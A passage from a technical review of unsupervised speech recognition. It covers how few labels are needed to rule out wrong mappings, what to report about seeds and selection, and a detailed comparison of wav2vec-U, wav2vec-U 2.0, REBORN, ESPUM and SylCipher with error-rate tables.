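A few labels can rule out a mapping that is mostly wrong. Suppose a wrong mapping gets at most 10% of phonemes right. The chance that it gets 8 or more right in 10 independent checks is at most

$$\binom{10}{8}0.1^8\,0.9^2 + \binom{10}{9}0.1^9\,0.9 + 0.1^{10} \approx 3.7\times10^{-7}$$

That is about 4 in 10 million. Tasks with fewer possible outputs need more checks, because a wrong mapping is more likely to give the correct output by chance.

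| Accuracy of the wrong mapping | Chance of 8 or more correct out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 in 10 million |
| 25% | 4 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 5 in 100 |

The checks must be independent, so it is better to take one phoneme from each of ten recordings by different speakers than ten phonemes from one sentence. The person labelling the phonemes should write down what they hear before looking at the model's output.

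Ten checks give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If 8 are correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. Ten checks can also miss a small relabeling. If a model swaps two phonemes that together make up 6% of speech, ten random checks have a 54% chance of including neither. Checking each phoneme once or twice is a better way to find such errors, and takes 39 to 78 labels for English.

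The threshold also matters when a designer tests many models. A mapping with 10% accuracy gets 4 or more correct in about 1.3% of tests. Among 40 such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one reaches 4 is about 40%, but the chance that any reaches 8 is about 1 in 70,000.

Someone who can collect unpaired data can usually also find a few labels. Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues (2020), in *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning*, point out that the PanLex project has word lists of at least 20 entries for 6,854 language varieties. They consider it unrealistic to develop a system without any paired data.

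### What to report

Many systems that learn without labels still depend on them during development. Wang and colleagues stop training their syllable recogniser when its error on paired validation data levels off. According to Baevski and colleagues, Chen and colleagues' earlier adversarial recogniser also relied on labelled data for model selection. Artetxe and colleagues note that even a label-free criterion usually depends on labels indirectly, because its designers needed paired data to find out that it works. They recommend developing a system on one language pair, evaluating it on others, and keeping the test set out of all decisions.

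A report on a model trained without labels should therefore include:

- The number of seeds for each setting, with the result of every seed. Wang and colleagues give character error rates of 33.0%, 33.4%, 33.2% and 34.1% for four seeds of a system without a discriminator, which shows that it is stable.
- The share of runs that converged, and the definition of convergence. If nine runs in ten fail, ten seeds will all fail 35% of the time, and a designer needs 29 seeds for a 95% chance of at least one success. Wang and colleagues found that a syllable-level version of wav2vec-U failed at all four settings they tried, but they list only one result per setting. At that failure rate, four single runs would all fail about two times in three.
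- The selection rule, the data on which the designers computed it, and whether they fixed it before they saw any test results.
- All labels that influenced tuning, including those for stopping, for choosing settings and for developing the selection rule itself. Labels for a final check should be separate from these.

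## A complete case: speech recognition from unpaired speech and text

The published results for wav2vec-U include most of the items on that list, so it is a good system to follow from raw recordings to a final error rate. A recording has no markers showing where one phoneme ends and the next begins. This problem had shown up in two earlier systems, and wav2vec-U was designed to address it.

### The boundary problem

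In 2018, Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using phoneme boundaries that people had marked in the TIMIT recordings. With unrelated news text, a majority vote among six of their lookup-table models got 36% of phonemes right. A supervised network did about as well with 0.1% of the training labels, or roughly 160 labelled segments.

When Chen and colleagues switched to automatic boundaries in 2019, the phone error rate of their adversarial generator rose from 28.5% to 48.6%. To lower it again, they added a hidden Markov model (HMM), a statistical recogniser that treats each phoneme as a short chain of states. In each round, the generator transcribes the recordings, and an HMM learns from those transcripts and then finds better boundaries for the next round of adversarial training. The table gives phone error rates with matched text (the recordings' own transcripts, not paired with the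 audio).

| Round | Adversarial generator | HMM trained on its transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6% | 30.7% |
| 2 | 41.0% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 38.4% | 26.1% |

The first round of retraining on the system's own transcripts reduced the error rate by 18 points. The final error rate of 26.1% was the best result on TIMIT until wav2vec-U.

Poor boundaries also affect how a system should summarise a segment. Liu and colleagues compared averaging a segment's frame-by-frame outputs with picking one at random in their 2022 experiments on TIMIT. Averaging was slightly better with human boundaries and unmatched text (38.8% against 40.1%) but worse with automatic boundaries (62.1% against 57.6%), probably because a misplaced boundary mixes two phonemes into one average.

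### From recordings to phonemes

The wav2vec-U pipeline makes speech and text as similar as possible before adversarial training starts. On LibriSpeech, Baevski and colleagues used 960 hours of audiobook recordings and about 31 million sentences of text. The steps are:

1. **Silence removal.** An automatic detector cuts most pauses out of the audio.
2. **Features.** The pretrained network wav2vec 2.0 turns the audio into a list of 1,024 numbers every 20 milliseconds. It learned from 53,000 hours of unlabelled speech by picking the right code for a hidden stretch of audio from among wrong ones.
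3. **Clustering.** The k-means algorithm sorts these vectors into 128 clusters. A new segment begins wherever the cluster changes.
4. **Compression and averaging.** Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces each vector to the 512 directions in which the data vary most. The system averages the vectors within each segment, then averages neighbouring segments in pairs.
5. **Text.** A pronunciation tool converts the text into 39 phonemes, and the system inserts silence symbols.
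6. **Adversarial training.** The generator is a single convolution that covers four segments. With 512 numbers per segment and about 40 output symbols, it needs only about 90,000 parameters. The discriminator is a stack of three convolutions.
7. **Selection.** The label-free rule from the previous section picks one of 40 trained models.
8. **Self-training.** Larger recognisers learn from the chosen model's transcripts.

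The features come from the 15th of the network's 24 blocks, which was chosen using labelled speech. Baevski and colleagues trained a supervised phoneme recogniser on each block and found the lowest error, 7.5%, at block 15. They repeated the test in eight languages and then used the same block everywhere. Someone working on a new language can copy this choice without labels.

The clusters cut speech into pieces shorter than phonemes. The paper's table gives a precision of 93.5% and a recall of 37.9% for these boundaries on TIMIT, but the two numbers are probably swapped. According to Liu and colleagues, who later developed wav2vec-U 2.0, this step leaves about 28 segments per second on LibriSpeech, while the correct transcripts have about 10 phonemes per second. So only about a third of the boundaries can be real, although almost every real boundary may be among them.

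The search that produces the 40 models uses weights of 1.5 or 2.0 for the gradient penalty, 0.5 or 0.75 for the smoothness penalty, and 2 or 4 for the diversity loss. Each run has 150,000 steps, which alternate between training one network and the other, and each batch contains 160 recordings and 160 sentences. One run takes about 12 hours on a single GPU of the time, so a full search takes about 20 days of GPU time per language.

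### How much depends on preparation

Baevski and colleagues removed or changed parts of the preparation and counted a run as converged if its phoneme error fell below 40%. These results are for the harder LibriSpeech development set.

| Version | Runs that converged | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 21.4 ± 1.2% |
| Only 9.6 hours of speech and 3,000 sentences | 100% | 21.2 ± 1.1% |
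| 64 clusters instead of 128 | 100% | 23.1 ± 0.7% |
| 256 clusters | 100% | 22.3 ± 1.1% |
| 768 PCA dimensions instead of 512 | 90% | 28.0 ± 1.5% |
| No clustering | 0% | – |
| No PCA | 0% | – |
| No averaging of neighbouring segments | 0% | – |

The system needed surprisingly little speech and text, although its features came from a network trained on 53,000 hours of speech. Removing any one of the three preparation steps in the last rows made it fail completely.

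The development of wav2vec-U 2.0 shows why these steps matter. Liu and colleagues replaced the preparation steps one at a time and averaged eight runs per version. Each row below adds one change to the row above it.

| Change | Outputs per second | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|
| Original wav2vec-U | 14 | 18.8 ± 0.9% |
| Stop averaging neighbouring segments | 28 | Over 100% |
| Give an output only at every second segment | 14 | 18.5 ± 0.6% |
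| Stop clustering | 25 | Over 100% |
| Give an output only at every third feature vector | 16 | 19.0 ± 0.9% |
| Remove PCA | 16 | Over 100% |
| Normalise the features instead | 16 | 16.4 ± 0.7% |
| Add a linear layer | 16 | 15.9 ± 1.1% |
| Add an auxiliary loss | 16 | 13.6 ± 0.9% |

Clustering and averaging were therefore useful mainly because they lowered the output rate. An error rate can exceed 100% because extra phonemes count as errors. If a generator produces 25 different symbols in a second of speech that contains 10 phonemes, at least 15 are insertions, so the error rate is at least 150%.

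Liu and colleagues conclude that the output rate must be close to the true phoneme rate, but they don't test why. One likely reason is that real phoneme text rarely repeats a symbol. When three outputs cover one vowel, an untrained generator usually gives them different labels, so the merging step doesn't combine them. The discriminator then rewards the generator for turning those labels into a plausible sequence of three phonemes.

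PCA may matter because it gives the generator inputs of a suitable scale, rather than fewer inputs. Normalising all 1,024 features worked better than keeping 512 of them. Liu and colleagues also found that multiplying the normalised features by about 30 at the start of training was critical for convergence. The new system has a much simpler pipeline, and more than 80% of its runs converged, but it still depends on a carefully chosen scaling factor.

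### The auxiliary loss

The last change in the table addresses the risk that the generator produces common phoneme sequences whatever the recording contains. Liu and colleagues sort simple acoustic measurements of the raw audio into 64 clusters and train the generator's hidden layer to predict the cluster $c_t$ at each time $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\sum_t \log P(c_t \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the recording's sequence of features. This loss stays low only if the hidden layer retains information about the sound. Liu and colleagues overstate its effect when they say it ensures a close relation between output and speech, because the final layer could still swap two phonemes, or even ignore the hidden layer, without changing the loss. In practice, a single convolution has little capacity to produce fluent text while ignoring its input, so preserving the sound in the hidden layer probably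 helps a good deal.

The benefit depends on which clusters the hidden layer has to predict. With 64 acoustic clusters, phoneme error fell from 15.9% to 13.6%, but with 128 it rose to 16.8%. Clusters of wav2vec 2.0 features made little difference. Liu and colleagues needed labels to compare these options, because they measured phoneme error, but they report a similar trend in other languages.

### What self-training added

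The best-known wav2vec-U results come from combining adversarial training with self-training. After choosing a generator, Baevski and colleagues use it with a language model to transcribe the training audio, and train an HMM on the transcripts. They then transcribe the audio again with the HMM and train the large wav2vec 2.0 network on the new transcripts.

| Test | Error measured | Adversarial training | After self-training |
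|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, matched text | Phonemes | 16.6% | 11.3% |
| TIMIT, unmatched text | Phonemes | 24.4% | 18.6% |
| LibriSpeech, clean test set | Words | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| LibriSpeech, harder test set (test-other) | Words | 18.0% | 6.5% |
| Six other European languages, average | Words | 43.9% | 18.6% |
| Swahili | Words | 52.6% | 32.2% |

A stronger language model reduced the 6.5% to the headline figure of 5.9%. This was a strong result for 2021, close to the 5.8% of a good supervised system from 2019 trained on 960 hours of transcribed speech. But self-training removed almost two thirds of the word errors left after adversarial training.

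On TIMIT, wav2vec-U lowered the best error rate without labels from 26.1% to 11.3%, with retraining included in both figures. Before retraining, the adversarial generators differ much more, at 48.6% for Chen and colleagues and 16.6% for wav2vec-U. That improvement can't all be due to better adversarial training, because wav2vec-U also used features from a pretrained network, while Chen and colleagues used simple acoustic measurements.

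Self-training works because errors in the transcripts are partly random. If a generator labels most /n/ sounds correctly and scatters the rest among other phonemes, a new network will mainly learn the correct label. A consistent error is harder to remove. If the generator labels nearly every "ng" as /n/, the new network will learn to do the same unless the language model has repaired enough of the transcripts. This was the most common confusion in the 2022 TIMIT experiments of Liu and colleagues, where the generator labeled about 20% of "ng" sounds as /n/ even with human-marked boundaries. If the mapping is wrong throughout, self-training produces a more consistent version of the wrong mapping.

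Self-training can also hide differences between adversarial systems. On test-other, wav2vec-U 2.0 had a word error rate of 13.9%, and the original wav2vec-U had 18.0%. After self-training, the rates were 6.3% and 6.5%. More of the difference remained in the six other European languages, where wav2vec-U 2.0 averaged 15.3% and the original 18.6%. Supervised systems averaged 10.0% in those languages.

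### Learning the boundaries

*REBORN* (Tseng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses explicit segments, which wav2vec-U 2.0 had dropped, and trains a separate network to find better ones. It starts from a trained wav2vec-U model and alternates between two stages. The first improves the segment boundaries while the generator stays fixed, and the second trains the generator adversarially on the new segments.

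A boundary is a yes-or-no choice with no useful gradient, so the first stage uses reinforcement learning. The network samples a set of boundaries, the generator transcribes the resulting segments, and the training algorithm makes the sampled boundaries more or less likely according to a reward:

$$R = a\,(\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{old}} - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{new}}) \;-\; b\,\frac{\text{edits}}{L_{\text{old}}} \;+\; c\left(1 - \frac{|L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{old}}|}{L_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

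PPL is the transcript's perplexity under a phoneme language model, which is lower for more fluent text. $L$ is the transcript's length, "edits" is the number of changes from the previous round's transcript, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights.

Suppose an old transcript has 50 phonemes and a perplexity of 12. One set of boundaries changes three phonemes and lowers the perplexity to 10. Another shortens the transcript to 25 phonemes, requires 30 edits, and lowers the perplexity to 7. The perplexity term favours the second set, although that set has probably discarded half the sentence. The edit-distance and length terms favour the first.

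Tseng and colleagues found that the perplexity term alone made transcripts more fluent but not more accurate. Fluency alone is an unreliable training signal for the same reason that it is unreliable for choosing a model. The other two terms help only if the old transcripts are good, so REBORN can improve a working recogniser but can't train one from scratch.

REBORN learned segments smaller than phonemes, yet recognition improved, so the best segments for a recogniser may not be the phonemes a linguist would mark.

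### Matching statistics without a discriminator

A designer can also drop the discriminator and compare symbol frequencies directly. ESPUM, the system in *Unsupervised Speech Recognition with N-Skipgram and Positional Unigram Matching*, minimises

$$\sum_{l} \bigl\lVert P^{\text{text}}_{l} - P^{\text{speech}}_{l} \bigr\rVert_1 \;+\; \sum_{k} \bigl\lVert P^{\text{text}}_{k} - P^{\text{speech}}_{k} \bigr\rVert_1$$

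The first sum covers phoneme frequencies at each position $l$, and the second covers groups of two or three phonemes with gaps $k$ between them. ESPUM also uses a smoothness penalty and trains its boundary detector together with the recogniser.

Counting pairs at different gaps captures information about longer patterns without long lists of frequencies. In the language whose only sentences are ABC and DBE, exchanging C and E leaves the frequencies of adjacent pairs unchanged. The error shows up in pairs two positions apart, because the symbol two positions after A is C in real text and E in the generator's output. With 39 phonemes, each gap requires a table of 1,521 pairs, while there are about 90 million possible runs of five phonemes. An earlier system, EODM, matched runs of five, but it tracked only the 10,000 most common ones and needed batches of 50,000 symbols.

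Position frequencies were essential. On TIMIT, adjacent and gapped pairs alone gave a phoneme error of 71.6%, and adding position frequencies reduced it to 39.2%. The researchers took the idea of matching these frequencies from their earlier paper, *A Theory of Unsupervised Speech Recognition*. Adding groups of three reduced the error slightly further, but groups of four or five made the results worse, probably because their frequencies are harder to estimate.

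ESPUM was more stable than wav2vec-U but much less accurate. wav2vec-U failed to train when the smoothness weight was too low or too high, while ESPUM gave similar results for every weight from 0 to 16. With matched text, ESPUM's phoneme error rate was 39.1%, compared with 17.8% for wav2vec-U on the same test set. Self-training reduced these rates to 33.7% and 12.0%. ESPUM did find phoneme boundaries more accurately than wav2vec-U, which is further evidence that good boundaries don't guarantee good recognition.

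### Masked prediction and syllables

*Towards Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable-Level* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduced SylCipher, which uses neither a discriminator nor a pronunciation tool. The paper's August 2026 version tests SylCipher on more languages and compares it with a syllable-level adversarial system.

SylCipher cuts speech into syllable-like segments with a pretrained detector and sorts them into as many clusters as there are syllables in its text vocabulary. For English, hyphenation rules split the written words. A small transformer then processes both kinds of sequence, one at a time. Training hides some of the symbols and asks the network to predict them from the rest:

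$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\,\text{mean}\,\log q(\text{hidden symbols} \mid \text{visible symbols})$$

A second term trains the network to reproduce symbols visible in its input. Neither term compares speech with text, so the network could store them in separate regions and learn nothing about how they correspond. Limited capacity discourages this. Suppose speech and text each need $H$ bits in the network's internal code. If speech and text never share a code, the code must also record whether a sequence is speech or text, which takes one more bit when the two are equally common. A limit of $H$ bits therefore forces speech and text to use the same codes with the same frequencies.

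Wang and colleagues prove that this leads to the correct mapping if the syllable boundaries are right, each speech cluster corresponds to exactly one syllable, and the language satisfies the conditions of earlier theory. The real system has no exact limit on its code. It uses only two transformer layers and randomly replaces 30% of the internal vectors with entries from a small shared table.

Training then refines the boundaries and finally matches symbol statistics much as ESPUM does. The table gives character error rates on the clean part of LibriSpeech, obtained without a pronunciation tool. Unmatched text comes from other books.

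| System | Text units | Matched text | Unmatched text |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec-U | Characters | 35.6% | 43.3% |
| REBORN | Characters | 37.8% | 76.6% |
| Statistic matching alone | Syllables | 35.5% | 57.7% |
| SylCipher, masked prediction only | Syllables | 43.5% | 48.6% |
| SylCipher, with refined boundaries | Syllables | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| SylCipher, with statistic matching | Syllables | 21.8% | 35.9% |
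| SylCipher, after self-training | Syllables | 17.5% | 33.3% |

Masked prediction alone did worse than wav2vec-U, and statistic matching alone did about as well as wav2vec-U on matched text. The large improvement came from using masked prediction first and then statistic matching. Masked prediction probably gets close enough that matching simple frequencies can correct many of the remaining errors.

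On Mandarin, using romanised syllables with tone marks, SylCipher had a phone error of 24.9% before self-training and 12.2% after. The 24.9% is the fairer comparison with wav2vec-U's 76.2%, since wav2vec-U had no self-training in this test. Statistic matching alone achieved 26.5% before self-training and 14.9% after, so most of the advantage over wav2vec-U doesn't depend on masked prediction.

### Systems with a pronunciation tool

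On English, systems that convert text to phonemes still do much better than SylCipher. For unmatched LibriSpeech text, Wang and colleagues list errors of 13.3% for wav2vec-U, 12.2% for wav2vec-U 2.0 and 8.3% for REBORN, against 35.9% for SylCipher. The phoneme systems' results are for the development set, and the table may mix word and character errors. The 13.3% matches the word error that Baevski and colleagues report for that set. If it is a word error, the gap is even larger than it looks, because one wrong character makes a whole word wrong.

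The same problem affects a comparison in three other languages. In a table of phone and character error rates, Wang and colleagues report a lower rate for SylCipher than for the phoneme-based wav2vec-U in Dutch (35.6% against 40.2%). But the wav2vec-U figures for Dutch, German and French all match the word error rates in Baevski and colleagues' paper, so the Dutch result is not good evidence that syllables can replace a pronunciation tool.

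### Is the discriminator to blame?

Wang and colleagues attribute the instability to adversarial training, but their tables support a narrower conclusion because the systems also use different text units. JSTTI, in the last column below, has no discriminator and an architecture similar to SylCipher's. All results are from before self-training. The English results use matched text where the paper specifies it.

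| Text units | Error measured | Adversarial system | System without a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| English characters | Characters | wav2vec-U: 35.6% | JSTTI: 81.4% |
| English syllables | Syllables | wav2vec-U design: 115.7% at best | SylCipher: 25.5% |
| Mandarin, parts of syllables | Phones | wav2vec-U: 76.2% | JSTTI: 100% |
| Mandarin syllables | Phones | Not tested | SylCipher: 24.9% |

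JSTTI also failed with units smaller than syllables, and the adversarial system did far better on English characters. The choice of unit therefore matters at least as much as the discriminator. The Mandarin result doesn't separate their effects, because wav2vec-U had to produce the individual letters of romanised syllables while SylCipher produced whole syllables.

The most direct comparison is on English syllables, where the system without a discriminator clearly outperformed the adversarial one. However, the adversarial system was the wav2vec-U design with its old penalty weights, applied to about 2,000 syllables instead of 40 phonemes. Wav2vec-U fails even on phonemes when its output rate is wrong, so this test shows only that the design doesn't transfer to syllables without changes, not that no adversarial system could learn them.

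Training without a discriminator can also be unreliable. SylCipher's masked prediction diverged when Wang and colleagues trained it only on Taigi, a language of Taiwan with little available data. For such languages they had to start with statistic matching. SylCipher also became unstable when the boundary detector produced too many segments, and ESPUM's training was unstable on raw speech features. The four seeds that gave nearly identical results in the previous section tested only statistic matching, and the published settings for the whole of SylCipher list a single seed.

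The evidence shows that adversarial training works only within a narrow range of settings. In that range, wav2vec-U converged in every baseline run and was far more accurate than ESPUM, but changing the output rate, feature scale or text unit can move training out of the range and make it fail completely. The designer has to find the range again for each new kind of data.

### What remains hard

Every system here depends on a link between writing and sound. When Liu and colleagues trained wav2vec-U 2.0 on letters instead of phonemes, using recordings of a single English speaker, its word error rate rose from 14.4% to 64.0%. English spelling is irregular, so the generator had to learn to spell as well as to recognise sounds. Using syllables reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues note that Hebrew and Arabic writing leaves out vowels, which could make words hard to split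 into syllables.

Mismatched text is the other persistent problem. On TIMIT, using text from other recordings raised the phoneme error rate of wav2vec-U from 16.6% to 24.4%. The true increase may be larger, because Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that several TIMIT speakers read the same sentences, so the "unmatched" text can still contain sentences from the recordings.

On LibriSpeech, the mismatch raised wav2vec-U's character error by 8 points, less than for the systems that match statistics explicitly, which rose by 14 points (SylCipher) and 22 points (statistic matching alone). A loss that matches frequencies closely may also reproduce more of the differences between the two sources. REBORN's error doubled to 76.6%, which fits the warning that its reward needs good transcripts to start from.

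For a new language, finding text that resembles the recordings may therefore help more than changing the training method. With matched text, wav2vec-U had a character error rate of 35.6%, about the same as SylCipher's 35.9% with text from other books.
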